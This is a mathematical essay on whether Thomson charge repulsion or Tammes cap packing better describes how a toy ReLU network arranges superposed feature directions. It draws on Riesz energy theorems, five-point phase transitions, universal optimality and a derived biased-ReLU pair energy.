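# Thomson energy and Tammes packing as models of ReLU interference between features

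## The two sphere problems and the toy network they are meant to describe

A neural network passes information from one layer to the next as lists of numbers, and a list of m numbers is a point in m-dimensional space. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute, often treat each property of the input that a network represents as a direction in that space, and they call the property a feature. At most m directions can be mutually perpendicular in m dimensions, so if a network stores more than m features, some of their directions must lean towards or away from one another. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, in which one active feature produces a false signal in the output of another.

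In very small networks trained on artificial data, the stored feature directions settle into regular shapes, such as triangles and pentagons. These resemble the arrangements of electric charges spread over a sphere (the Thomson problem), and the comparison is still used. The Tammes problem also spreads points over a sphere, but it treats them as hard caps whose only constraint is that they must not overlap, whereas charges all repel one another at every distance. It isn't obvious which problem better describes features crowded into few dimensions.

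### Charges and caps

In 1904, in connection with an early model of the atom, the physicist J. J. Thomson posed the problem of placing N equal charges on the surface of a sphere so that their total energy is as small as possible. Each pair contributes 1 divided by the distance between its charges, so every charge repels every other, even one on the opposite side of the sphere. The lowest-energy arrangement puts two charges at opposite points and four at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

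The Dutch botanist Pieter Tammes came to his problem in a 1930 dissertation on the pores of pollen grains. The problem is to place N points on a sphere so that the smallest distance between any two is as large as possible. This is the same as asking how large N equal round stickers can be and still fit on a ball without overlapping. It is hard to prove that an arrangement is optimal, and mathematicians have done so only for 3 to 14 points and for 24.

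For ten points, the Thomson energy depends on all 45 pairs, while the Tammes score depends only on the closest ones. A point with room around it can therefore move slightly without changing the Tammes score, whereas a charge in the same place would move until the forces on it balanced. Both problems can be posed on spheres of any dimension, and the Riesz energies, a family with increasingly steep repulsion, lead from the Thomson problem to the Tammes problem.

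### The toy network

The comparison with charges comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who made it for a network small enough to write on one line. Its input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A matrix W squeezes the list into m hidden numbers, with m smaller than n. The transpose of the same matrix expands them again, the network adds a list of constants b (the bias), and a ReLU, the function that replaces every negative number by zero, gives the output:

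x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that stores feature i. Before the ReLU, output j is the sum of (Wⱼ·Wᵢ)xᵢ over all features i, plus bⱼ, so the geometry of the columns affects the output only through their dot products. If the columns have length 1, the dot product of two columns is the cosine of the angle between them. This cosine is the overlap of the two features, and it is positive when the angle is below 90 degrees, zero at 90, and negative above.

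The data are synthetic. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice. Training minimises the squared error between x and x′, summed over features and weighted by each feature's importance. For the comparison with sphere problems, all the weights are equal.

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) still uses this model, with the same ReLU and bias and with equal importances. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues prove theorems about the same formula in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

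Two features are enough to show what the bias does. Two columns of length 1 at an angle of 72 degrees, the angle between neighbours in a regular pentagon, have an overlap of cos 72° = 0.309. The figures that follow come from the formula, not from training.

- **Bias zero, feature 1 active at value 1.** The outputs are 1 and 0.309. The first is right and the second is pure interference.
- **Bias zero, both features active at 1.** Each output is 1.309. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates interference with this very pair inside a pentagon.
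- **Both biases −0.309, feature 1 active at 1.** The outputs are 0.691 and 0. The interference has gone, but the true signal has shrunk with it.

Rescaling the weights and bias partly repairs the shrinkage. As Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out, scaling the input of a ReLU by a positive number α scales its output by α too, so one can multiply b by α and W by the square root of α. With α = 1/0.691 = 1.447, the true output returns to 1 and the false one stays at 0. The repair is exact only at full strength. A feature active at 0.5 comes out as 1.447 × 0.5 − 0.447 = 0.276. A negative bias removes interference but distorts small values, and the balance between the two effects matters a good deal for which sphere problem applies.

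When two features are more than 90 degrees apart, the false signal is negative, so the ReLU removes it even with zero bias. The extreme case is an antipodal pair, two features stored in opposite directions along a single dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* for features that equal 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The hidden number is the first feature minus the second. With zero bias, the ReLU readout is exact unless both features are active, when the hidden number is zero and the network misses both, so the expected squared error is 2p². Storing one feature exactly and always answering 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of p, so the antipodal pair has the lower error whenever p is below one half. The ReLU is essential here because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however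 sparse the features are.

### The loss when one feature is active

To get from the network to a problem about points on a sphere, Elhage and colleagues sort the inputs by how many features are active and split the loss accordingly:

L = (1−S)ⁿLₙ + … + (1−S)Sⁿ⁻¹L₁ + SⁿL₀

Here Lₖ contains the errors on inputs with exactly k active features. As S approaches 1, the L₁ and L₀ terms dominate. L₀, the error on an all-zero input, only penalises positive biases, so the main term left to analyse is L₁, the one-sparse loss.

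For inputs to be sparse enough, the expected number of active features per input has to be small. *Emergent phases of superposition* uses that average as its measure of sparsity. Inputs with two active features are (n−1)(1−S)/(2S) times as common as inputs with one. For five features, each active 5% of the time, the ratio is about 0.1. For 400 features, each active 1% of the time, it is about 2, so inputs with two active features are more common even though each feature is rare. Elhage and colleagues offer a partial defence for larger models. In the arrangements they found, each feature interferes with only a few others, which makes it less likely that several interferences add up on one output.

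Suppose now that feature i alone is active, at value xᵢ. The hidden vector is xᵢWᵢ. Output i is ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖²xᵢ + bᵢ) and should equal xᵢ. Any other output j is ReLU((Wᵢ·Wⱼ)xᵢ + bⱼ) and should equal zero. The full L₁ averages the squared errors over all values of xᵢ between 0 and 1. Setting xᵢ = 1 gives the simpler form on which the comparison rests:

Σᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)²

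Elhage and colleagues call the first sum "feature benefit". This sum falls as the network represents more features at their proper strength. The second sum is interference, which depends on the angles between the directions.

Without a ReLU, the same network has an interference term equal to the sum of (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², so an overlap of −0.5 adds as much to the loss as one of +0.5, and the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU and zero bias, negative overlaps add nothing to the loss, but only as long as features fire one at a time. For example, three directions at 120 degrees to each other in a plane all have overlaps of −1/2, so, as Shi and colleagues show, the network recovers any single active feature exactly, at any strength. If all three fire equally, however, the vectors cancel and the hidden state is the same as for an empty input, so no decoder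 could tell the two inputs apart.

### The wording of the Thomson comparison

Elhage and colleagues write that this formula is "vaguely similar" to the Thomson problem. They assume that all features have equal importance, that a fixed number of them have vectors of length 1 while the rest have length 0, and that every bias is zero. Feature benefit is then constant, and the remaining problem is to place points on a sphere to minimise the sum of ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)², which they call "a slightly unusual energy function".

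The ReLU energy differs more than slightly from the Thomson energy. Two charges repel at any distance, and their energy grows without limit as they approach each other. At zero bias, two features stop interacting once the angle between them reaches 90 degrees, and even when they coincide, each adds an error of only 1 to the other's output. For example, four points on an ordinary sphere minimize the Thomson energy only when they form a tetrahedron. The ReLU energy is zero for the tetrahedron and also for a square around the equator, where every angle is 90 or 180 degrees. At zero bias, all arrangements without an acute angle have the same one-sparse loss.

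Later, the same paper hedges less, describing the network as solving, "in a very real sense", a generalised version of the Thomson problem, without restricting the claim to unit lengths and zero bias. Yet it also reports that its trained pentagons have a slight negative bias and lengths that differ from 1. Any five directions in a plane include two that are less than 90 degrees apart. So the stated conditions fail in the smallest two-dimensional case where positive overlaps are unavoidable and a theory of repulsion could be useful.

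The comparison is still in use. In a September 2026 survey meant to recruit mathematicians to AI safety, Levine wrote that the training problem "resembles the Thomson problem" of unit charges on a sphere, and that regular polytopes appear in the solutions to both. In a footnote, he limited the resemblance to much the same special case: one active feature, equal importances, zero bias and columns of unit length.

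### Where the caps come in

Right after the Thomson passage, Elhage and colleagues note that a negative bias can turn small positive interference into what is in effect negative interference, which the ReLU removes, so it adds no loss in the one-sparse case. This points toward packing rather than the Thomson problem, though they don't make that connection. If every column has length 1 and every bias equals −t, for some t between 0 and 1, a pair with overlap t or less contributes nothing to the interference sum. (If the bias removes the interference at xᵢ = 1, it also removes it at every smaller value, because the false signal shrinks with xᵢ while the bias stays fixed.) All interference therefore vanishes exactly when every two directions are separated by at least the angle whose cosine is t. Equivalently, if each direction is the center of a cap whose angular radius is half that angle, no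 two caps overlap.

If a network uses a negative bias of size t to remove all interference, it does best with the smallest t that works, because a larger t also subtracts more from the true signal. For N directions, the smallest possible t is the largest overlap in a Tammes arrangement, provided that this overlap isn't negative, so this favors spreading the points as in Tammes packing. The argument assumes, however, that the network removes all interference. Squared error penalizes a small leftover very lightly, so letting some interference through may add less error than a stronger bias would.

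A theorem by Ivanitskiy and colleagues identifies a part of the problem that the closest pair does determine. It restricts inputs to zeros and ones and requires only that the right outputs be nonzero, not that their values be accurate. With at most one active feature, a suitable bias for output i is minus the largest positive value of Wᵢ·Wⱼ, and the smaller dot products don't matter. With up to two active features, the sum of the two largest positive values and the magnitude of the most negative one must be less than ‖Wᵢ‖². An antipodal pair fails this test. The theorem identifies the overlap that sets the bias, but its criterion is pass-or-fail, so unlike a squared loss, it doesn't rank the arrangements that pass.

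In a 2022 footnote about the network without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues contrast its interference, a sum of squared dot products, with coherence, a measure from compressed sensing that takes only the largest dot product in absolute value. Coherence isn't quite the Tammes criterion, because it treats overlaps of −0.9 and +0.9 as equally bad, while Tammes and the ReLU both treat the negative one as harmless. How the sum and the maximum relate in the ReLU model is not settled. One open problem in Levine's survey is to prove or refute that penalising the average squared dot product during training lowers the coherence of the best solution, compared with training on the task loss alone.

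## Theorems on the energies that join Thomson to Tammes

Mathematicians have worked out much of how penalizing every pair of points on a sphere relates to penalizing only the closest pair. Their main tool is the family of Riesz energies, which has one adjustable exponent, s. Some arrangements are optimal for only part of the range of s, and others for all of it.

### From every pair to the closest pair

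The Riesz s-energy of N points is the sum over all pairs

Eₛ = Σ 1/dˢ

where d is the straight-line distance between the two points of a pair. On the ordinary sphere, s = 1 gives the Thomson problem. (Some authors count every pair twice, which doubles the energy but doesn't change which arrangement has the least.) For directions of length 1 with overlap c, the squared distance is 2 − 2c, so each pair adds (2 − 2c)^(−s/2). This quantity falls steadily as the two directions move apart, and even for opposite directions it is 2^(−s), not zero.

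At s = 0 every pair adds exactly 1, so the energy is the same for every arrangement. For very small s, 1/dˢ is approximately 1 + s·ln(1/d), and only the second term depends on where the points are. Minimising the energy then amounts to minimising the sum of ln(1/d), called the logarithmic energy, which is equivalent to maximising the product of all the distances. For this reason, Brauchart and Grabner (2014), in *Distributing many points on spheres*, treat the logarithmic energy as the limiting case s → 0.

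As the exponent s grows, the closest pairs supply more of the energy. For one pair at distance 1.0 and another at 1.2, the contributions at s = 1 are 1 and 0.83, so the wider pair supplies 45% of the total. At s = 50 they are 1 and 0.00011, so it would take thousands of pairs at 1.2 to contribute as much as a single pair at 1.0.

The general proof takes only a few lines. N points form M = N(N−1)/2 pairs. If the closest pair is at distance δ, that pair alone contributes 1/δˢ, and no other pair contributes more, so

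1/δˢ ≤ Eₛ ≤ M/δˢ.

Let δ* be the closest distance in a Tammes arrangement and δₛ the closest distance in an arrangement that minimises Eₛ. The minimiser can't have more energy than the Tammes arrangement, so 1/δₛˢ ≤ M/δ*ˢ. Taking the s-th root gives

δ* · M^(−1/s) ≤ δₛ ≤ δ*.

As s grows, M^(−1/s) approaches 1, so δₛ approaches δ*. If the minimisers converge to an arrangement, its closest distance is δ*, so it solves the Tammes problem. *Asymptotics of best-packing on rectifiable sets* (Borodachov, Hardin and Saff, 2006) gives the equivalent statement that the s-th root of the minimum energy tends to 1/δ*.

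The guarantee improves slowly as s increases. For ten points, which form 45 pairs, the inequality ensures nothing useful at s = 1. It ensures that the closest distance is within about 7% of the best possible at s = 50, and within about 1% at s = 500.

Every limit of minimisers is a Tammes solution, but when the Tammes problem has several solutions, the minimisers may approach only one of them.

### What "long-range" means

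The Thomson energy is often called long-range, and this can be made precise. Suppose a large number N of points are spread evenly over the ordinary sphere, and consider the energy between one point and the rest. The cap within distance r of that point covers r²/4 of the sphere, so the ring between distances r and 2r holds 3Nr²/4 points. Each contributes roughly 1/rˢ, so the ring's total contribution is proportional to N·r^(2−s).

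At s = 1, each ring contributes twice as much as the ring inside it, because its additional points more than offset their greater distance. Half of a charge's energy comes from charges more than 60 degrees away. At s = 2, the dimension of the surface, all the rings contribute equally. At s = 3, each ring contributes half as much as the one inside it, so the nearest neighbours supply most of the energy.

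The same count works on a sphere of any dimension d, where the surface has d dimensions and the surrounding space has d + 1. When s < d, the total energy grows like N², as Borodachov and colleagues note and as expected when every point interacts appreciably with every other. When s > d, it grows like N^(1+s/d), because the spacing between neighbours, proportional to N^(−1/d), determines each point's energy. When s = d, about log N rings contribute equally, so the total grows like N² log N. Brauchart and Grabner describe long-range and short-range interactions as mixed at s = d, although the methods for the short-range case apply for all s ≥ d.

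A long-range energy, with s below d, still depends on the local pattern. Any even spread gives the same N² term, but the arrangement of neighbours affects a smaller term of order N^(1+s/d), which distinguishes one even spread from another. On the sphere, minimisers in both regimes become uniformly distributed as N grows, so an even overall spread of features is no evidence for either kind of repulsion. These results concern large N, and we can infer little about five or ten points from the threshold s = d.

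The Thomson problem is also difficult to apply to a network with many hidden dimensions because the electrostatic exponent depends on the dimension of the space. Cohn and Kumar (2006), in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, single out the power m − 2 in m dimensions as the natural generalisation of Coulomb's law because it keeps the potential harmonic, meaning that its value at any point away from the charge equals its average over a small sphere around that point. This gives s = 1 in three dimensions, while the corresponding potential in a plane is logarithmic. The sphere in m dimensions has dimension d = m − 1, so the Coulomb exponent is d − 1, one below the short-range threshold s = d.

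In 30 dimensions the Coulomb exponent is 28, so "the Thomson problem" could mean either s = 28 or the familiar s = 1. A pair with overlap 0.3 is at distance √1.4, and a perpendicular pair is at √2. The overlapping pair has 1.2 times the energy of the perpendicular pair at s = 1, but about 147 times as much at s = 28. Anyone who tests whether 30-dimensional features behave like charges therefore has to state which s they mean.

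### Five points on the ordinary sphere

Five is the smallest number of points for which the best arrangement on the ordinary sphere changes with s. The two candidates are the triangular bipyramid and the square pyramid. The bipyramid has a point at each pole and three at the corners of an equilateral triangle on the equator. The pyramid has one point at the north pole and four at the corners of a horizontal square, whose height can vary.

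In 1977 Melnyk, Knop and Smith found numerically that the bipyramid has the lower energy up to about s = 15.048, where a square pyramid replaces it. *The 5 Electron Case of Thomson's Problem* (Schwartz, 2010) proved with computer assistance that the bipyramid is the unique minimiser at s = 1 and s = 2. *The Phase Transition in Five Point Energy Minimization* (Schwartz, 2016) proved that, among positive exponents, the bipyramid is the unique minimiser exactly when s is below 15.0480773927797….

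Schwartz proved that a square pyramid is the unique minimiser from the threshold up to s = 15 + 25/512, an interval less than a thousandth wide. For larger finite s, good numerical evidence suggests that a square pyramid is still the minimiser, but his theorem establishes only that the bipyramid is not.

No computer can check infinitely many exponents and arrangements one at a time, so Schwartz, following an observation by Alexander Tumanov, replaced the power laws with a handful of energies built from powers of 4 − d². If the bipyramid minimises a suitable set of these, it also minimises the Riesz energy over a range of s. A program then divided the space of five-point arrangements into small blocks, computed a lower bound on the energy in each, and discarded the blocks whose bound exceeded the bipyramid's energy. This fails near the threshold, where some pyramids have almost as low an energy.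 For those, Schwartz used a procedure that lowers the energy of a nearly symmetric arrangement while moving it to one with two perpendicular planes of mirror symmetry, which the bipyramid and the square pyramids both have. *Divide and Conquer* (Schwartz, 2023, revised September 2026) gives the current version of the argument, separating the proof into seven parts that different readers can check independently. It also states that the bipyramid and one square pyramid tie at the threshold itself.

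The energies are simple enough to calculate by hand. The bipyramid has six pairs at distance √2 (each pole with each equatorial point), three at √3 and one at 2. Using the energy of a single perpendicular pair as the unit, its total is

6 + 3·(2/3)^(s/2) + (1/2)^(s/2).

For the pyramid, let the square lie a height h below the equator. The squared distance is then 2 + 2h from the top point to each corner, 2 − 2h² along each side of the square, and 4 − 4h² along each diagonal. In the same unit, the total is

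4·(1 + h)^(−s/2) + (4 + 2·2^(−s/2))·(1 − h²)^(−s/2).

Minimising the second expression over h gives the following values, which are calculations from these formulas and not figures from Schwartz's proof.

| Exponent s | Bipyramid energy | Best pyramid energy | Best h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.157 | 9.169 | 0.243 |
| 15.048 | 6.147 | 6.147 | 0.139 |
| 50 | 6.000 | 5.258 | 0.072 |
| 200 | 6.000 | 4.579 | 0.028 |

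At s = 1 the two energies differ by only about 0.14%. At the threshold, the minimiser jumps from the bipyramid to a pyramid whose base lies 0.139 below the equator. Since both arrangements are minima there, an optimiser with an exponent near 15 could settle in either one, depending on where it started. Past the threshold, the pyramid's base rises slowly towards the equator. *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres* reports similar behaviour elsewhere, where many optimal arrangements vary in simple, low-dimensional families as the energy function changes.

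The Tammes problem for five points has infinitely many solutions. The largest possible minimum angle is 90 degrees, and every solution consists of two opposite poles and three equatorial points at least 90 degrees apart. Equatorial gaps of 120 degrees give the bipyramid. If the gaps are 90, 90 and 180 degrees instead, the two poles and the two opposite equatorial points form a square, and the fifth point is the apex of a pyramid over it. This is the square pyramid with h = 0, turned on its side. A continuum of other solutions lies between these two, and they all tie under the Tammes criterion. They also tie under the one-sparse loss at zero bias, since none of them contains an acute angle.

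Bondarenko, Hardin and Saff proved in *Mesh ratios for best-packing and limits of minimal energy configurations* (2012) that the minimisers of the Riesz energy approach only one of these solutions as s → ∞, the pyramid with its base on the equator. They remark that this is perhaps surprising, because the pyramid has eight contacts, the most of any five-point solution, while the bipyramid has six. If only the closest pairs matter, one would expect the minimisers to approach the solution with the fewest contacts.

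The flat pyramid never has the lowest energy at any finite s, because its energy in the table's unit is slightly more than 8, which is always higher than the bipyramid's. The pyramid that has lower energy than the bipyramid at large s has its base slightly below the equator. Lowering the base by h lengthens four of the eight contacts in proportion to h, but shortens the other four only in proportion to h². At large s, a small h can therefore make the first four pairs contribute almost nothing while hardly changing the other four. As s grows, this h tends to zero and the pyramid's energy tends to 4, compared with 6 for the bipyramid.

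The other solutions cannot loosen their contacts in this way. Suppose one pole moves while the three equatorial points stay fixed. If the gaps between those points are not 90, 90 and 180 degrees, the centre of the sphere lies strictly inside their triangle, so some positively weighted sum of their directions is zero. The same weighted sum of the pole's overlaps with them is then zero wherever the pole goes, so the pole can move away from one point only by moving towards another. In the flat pyramid, two of the equatorial points are opposite each other and their directions cancel, which leaves both poles free to lean away from the third. The s → ∞ limit therefore selects the Tammes solution whose contacts are easiest to loosen, not the one with the fewest contacts.

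### Arrangements that win at every exponent

For some numbers of points there is no transition, because one arrangement is optimal for every s. Cohn and Kumar call an arrangement universally optimal if it minimises the total energy for every completely monotone function of the squared distance. Such a function is nonnegative and decreasing, and its successive derivatives alternate in sign. All inverse powers are completely monotone, and so is exponential decay. A universally optimal arrangement must also solve the Tammes problem, because an arrangement with a larger minimum distance would have less energy once s was large enough.

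The simplest case is when N points can form a regular simplex, in which all distances are equal, such as a triangle in the plane or a tetrahedron in space. The simplex then minimizes the energy for any energy function that is decreasing and convex in squared distance. The proof uses the tangent to the energy function at the simplex's squared distance. A convex function never lies below its tangent, so the energy of any arrangement is at least the sum of the tangent's values at its squared distances. That sum depends only on the total of the squared distances, which equals N² minus the squared length of the sum of the N vectors, and so can't exceed N². The tangent slopes downwards, so its sum is lowest when the total is N², and the simplex reaches that total.

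For other shapes, Cohn and Kumar use a criterion based on k, the number of different overlaps between distinct points. An arrangement is universally optimal if every polynomial of degree up to 2k − 1 has the same average over its points as over the whole sphere. The octahedron has two overlaps, 0 and −1, so polynomials up to degree 3 have to match. Terms of odd degree average to zero over both by symmetry. The average of x² is 1/3 over the octahedron, since two of its six points have x² = 1 and the others have x² = 0, and it is also 1/3 over the sphere. Products such as xy average to zero over both, so the octahedron meets the criterion.

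In two dimensions, every regular polygon passes. On the ordinary sphere, the universally optimal arrangements are:

- two opposite points
- three points in an equilateral triangle around a great circle
- four points in a regular tetrahedron
- six points in a regular octahedron
- twelve points in a regular icosahedron

Cohn and Kumar explain that Leech's earlier classification of arrangements in equilibrium under every force law rules out any other universal optima. The cube and the dodecahedron are not universally optimal, despite their symmetry. For five points the only candidate is the bipyramid, since a universal optimum has to be a Tammes solution, but Cohn and Kumar found a square pyramid with lower energy when the potential is the seventh power of 4 − d². *Experimental study of energy-minimizing point configurations on spheres* notes that Tammes solutions exist for every number of points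 in every dimension but are rarely universally optimal.

The shapes on the list are the ones people tend to recognise in a trained network, and both models predict them. Five features of equal length in a plane form a regular pentagon whether they repel like charges or pack like caps. Other numbers of features in two hidden dimensions also form regular polygons under both models, so the pentagons of Elhage and colleagues are not evidence for Thomson over Tammes. A tetrahedron, octahedron or icosahedron in three dimensions isn't evidence either.

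This difficulty also arises in higher dimensions. In m dimensions, m + 1 points in a regular simplex are universally optimal, and so are 2m points in m mutually perpendicular antipodal pairs. A network that stored 60 features in 30 dimensions as perpendicular antipodal pairs would match solutions to both the Tammes problem and the Riesz problem at every s.

None of this proves that these shapes are optimal for a ReLU network. Cohn and Kumar's general theorem doesn't apply to the ReLU pair energy, because that energy is exactly zero over a range of distances, and a completely monotone function can't reach zero before the greatest distance unless it is zero everywhere. Their argument for the simplex does apply, because the ReLU energy at a fixed bias is decreasing and convex in the squared distance.

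Evidence is more useful at numbers of features for which the two problems have different solutions, but even there, some arrangements can fit both. For five equal-length features in three dimensions, a bipyramid would fit both problems, because it is the Thomson solution and also one of the Tammes solutions. A square pyramid with its base on the equator would fit Tammes but count against Thomson.

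When a network has many features in many dimensions, researchers may not know what shape to look for. Cohn (2016) writes in *Packing, coding, and ground states* that nobody knows whether the densest packings of balls in high-dimensional flat space are ordered or disordered. If disordered packings can also be optimal on high-dimensional spheres, a network could pack its features very efficiently without forming a shape researchers would recognise.

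## Derivation of the pair energy that a biased ReLU produces

The theorems on Riesz energies don't settle which arrangements have the lowest loss in a ReLU network, because interference depends on the angle between two features in a different way. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived a closed formula for the one-sparse loss that shows this dependence for any lengths, angles and biases. Each input in their data has exactly one active feature, chosen with equal probability, and its strength x is uniform between 0 and 1.

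The formula has many cases, but it becomes short if every feature has the same squared length u and every output has the same bias, zero or negative. We write this bias as −βu, where β, the relative threshold, is the size of the bias as a fraction of the squared length. The results below are calculated from the formula and are not training results.

### From the loss to a pair energy

Suppose one feature is active at strength x. Its own output is ReLU(ux − βu), which is zero when x is below β and u(x − β) otherwise, while the correct output is x. If the network ignored the feature, the average squared error would be 1/3, so multiplying every error by 3 gives a loss per feature, H, on a scale where an ignored feature costs 1. Expanding the square, the feature's own output contributes

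3∫x² dx − 6u∫x(x − β) dx + 3u²∫(x − β)² dx,

where the integral of x² runs from 0 to 1 and the other two run from β to 1. They come to

1 − u(1 − β)²(2 + β) + u²(1 − β)³.

Now take another feature whose overlap with the active one is κ. Its output should be zero, but before the ReLU it is u(κx − β). If κ is at most β, this is never positive, so the ReLU removes the false signal at every strength. Call such a positive overlap cleared. If κ is larger than β, a false signal appears once x passes β/κ, and its contribution is

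3u²∫(κx − β)² dx = u²(κ − β)³/κ,

with the integral running from β/κ to 1. Adding everything up,

H = 1 − u(1 − β)²(2 + β) + u²[(1 − β)³ + Σ(κ − β)³/κ],

where the sum runs over the feature's overlaps κ above β. Putting equal lengths and biases into the formula of Chen, Lau and colleagues gives the same expression. If features have different neighbours, the sum is an average over features.

Only the last sum depends on the angles, so with u and β fixed, minimising the loss over directions means minimising the total of a pair energy. This energy is zero for κ ≤ β and (κ − β)³/κ for κ > β. The simplified loss of Elhage and colleagues, which sets x = 1, would give (κ − β)² above the threshold instead. The averaged energy is lower because a weakly active feature may not push its neighbour's output past the threshold. For κ = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the averaged energy is 0.054 and the simplified one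 is 0.09. At zero bias, both formulas reduce to κ².

### A soft repulsion with a finite range

The table compares the ReLU energy with the Thomson energy for two directions of length 1. The units are arbitrary, so only how each column changes is meaningful.

| Overlap κ | ReLU energy, β = 0 | ReLU energy, β = 0.2 | Thomson energy (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same direction) | 1 | 0.512 | infinite |
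| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.054 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.0033 | 0.845 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.791 |
| 0 (perpendicular) | 0 | 0 | 0.707 |
| −1 (opposite) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.2, the repulsion is zero at angles above about 78 degrees. Just below that angle it is extremely weak, because the energy initially grows as the cube of the overlap's excess over β. An overlap of 0.21 gives an energy of about 0.000005. Riesz energies have no such cutoff at any exponent.

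The difference is just as large at short distances. The ReLU energy never exceeds (1 − β)³, and the force falls to zero as two directions merge, because rotating one of two identical directions by a small angle changes their overlap only in proportion to the square of that angle. At zero bias, the energy is cos²θ for angles θ below 90 degrees, so its slope is steepest at 45 degrees and zero at 0 degrees. If the features' lengths are fixed, interference alone therefore only weakly separates two features that start almost parallel.

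Some energies ignore the sign of an overlap, as coherence does. *On the Search for Tight Frames of Low Coherence* modifies the Riesz energies so that opposite directions have infinite energy, and shows that the minimisers approach the arrangements of lowest coherence as the exponent grows. Chen, Gonzales and colleagues (2019), in *Universal optimal configurations for the p-frame potentials*, study the sum of |κ|ᵖ, whose minimisers have the same limit. For four vectors in a plane and any p above 2, they prove that the minimiser is a fan with 45 degrees between neighbours, unique up to rotation and reversing vectors. Under the ReLU energy at zero bias, three pairs in this fan each contribute κ² = 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Reversing some of the vectors can lower the total to 0.5 but not to zero, whereas a square has zero energy.

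### Why the universal-optimality theorem doesn't carry over

The exact zero means that Cohn and Kumar's theorem on completely monotone energies cannot be applied directly. For a particular shape, however, the theorem needs only finitely many derivatives to have the right sign, so it might still have covered the ReLU. Cohn and Kumar state that 2k derivatives are enough for a shape with k different overlaps, or 2k − 1 if the shape consists of antipodal pairs. Chen, Gonzales and colleagues prove the 2k version.

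In terms of the overlap κ, the right sign means that the energy and each required derivative are never negative. Above the threshold, the ReLU energy is κ² − 3βκ + 3β² − β³/κ, and its derivatives are

- first: (κ − β)²(2κ + β)/κ²
- second: 2 − 2β³/κ³
- third: 6β³/κ⁴
- fourth: −24β³/κ⁵

For any β above zero, the first three are positive above the threshold and the fourth is negative. (The third also jumps from 0 to 6/β at the threshold, so the energy isn't smooth enough for a theorem about four derivatives even before one looks at the sign.)

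A regular simplex has a single overlap and needs only two derivatives, so the tangent-line proof still works for it. A pentagon has two overlaps and needs four derivatives, while an icosahedron, with three overlaps and antipodal pairs, needs five. The theorem therefore doesn't cover these two shapes, which are among the simplest with positive overlaps. They may still be optimal for a ReLU, but someone has to check them separately. *On the Search for Tight Frames of Low Coherence* restates a theorem of Fejes Tóth that equally spaced points on a circle are optimal for every decreasing energy that is convex in the distance. That theorem doesn't apply either, because the ReLU energy flattens out at short distances and so isn't convex there.

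Cohn and Kumar show that the gap in the theory is real. They give an energy that is decreasing and convex in the squared distance, but for which the icosahedron isn't even a local minimum. For twelve points, this energy is lowest when three points coincide at each corner of a tetrahedron.

With the ReLU at zero bias, an icosahedron of twelve features has the same loss as an octahedron with two features on each corner. Each vertex of the icosahedron has five neighbours at overlap 1/√5, so its interference sum is 5 × 1/5 = 1. In the doubled octahedron, each feature has one twin at overlap 1 and no other positive overlaps, so its sum is also 1. In both cases H = 1 − 2u + 2u², which has a minimum of 0.5 at u = 1/2. A network that stored six of the twelve features perfectly and ignored the rest would have the same average loss, so at zero bias, spreading all twelve evenly over the sphere is no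 better than dropping half of them. Any Riesz energy, by contrast, would be finite for the icosahedron and infinite for the doubled octahedron, where pairs of points coincide.

### Arrangements that cost nothing at zero bias

With β = 0 and u = 1, the loss per feature is the sum of κ² over positive overlaps. If no overlap is positive, the model recovers every feature exactly at every strength and H is zero. The number of features that can be stored this way therefore depends on how many directions fit into m dimensions with no two less than 90 degrees apart.

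At most 2m directions can fit in m dimensions if no two of them have a positive dot product, which a short induction proves. In one dimension, at most two directions are possible. In m dimensions, we pick one direction v of length 1 and subtract from every other direction its component along v. The dot product of two directions a and b then changes from a·b to a·b − (a·v)(b·v). Since a·v and b·v are both zero or negative, their product is zero or positive, so the new dot product is still not positive. The reduced vectors lie in m − 1 dimensions, and at most one of them is zero, the one opposite v. Going from m − 1 to m dimensions therefore adds at most two directions, v and its opposite.

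In any arrangement that meets this condition, we can link each pair of directions whose overlap is strictly negative and call each connected cluster a group. Directions in different groups are perpendicular, and a group that spans d dimensions has at most d + 1 members.

Suppose some weighted sum of directions in the group is zero, with weights not all zero. Moving the negative terms to the other side gives two expressions for the same vector, each with positive weights. The vector's squared length is a positively weighted sum of dot products between directions on different sides. None of these dot products is positive, so the vector is zero. Any direction missing from a nonempty side has no positive dot products with the directions on that side, and the weighted sum of those dot products is zero, so each one is zero. Because the group is connected, no direction can be missing. Every zero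 sum therefore uses all members of the group, with weights of one sign. If two zero sums weren't multiples of each other, subtracting a multiple of one from the other could cancel one member without canceling them all, which is impossible. There is therefore at most one zero sum, up to scaling, so the group has at most one more member than the space has dimensions.

Exactly 2m features must form m perpendicular antipodal pairs. With fewer features, more than one arrangement is possible. For example, six features in four dimensions can form two triangles in perpendicular planes, or a tetrahedron in three dimensions with an antipodal pair along the fourth. The triangles don't have to be regular, as long as no two features are less than 90 degrees apart.

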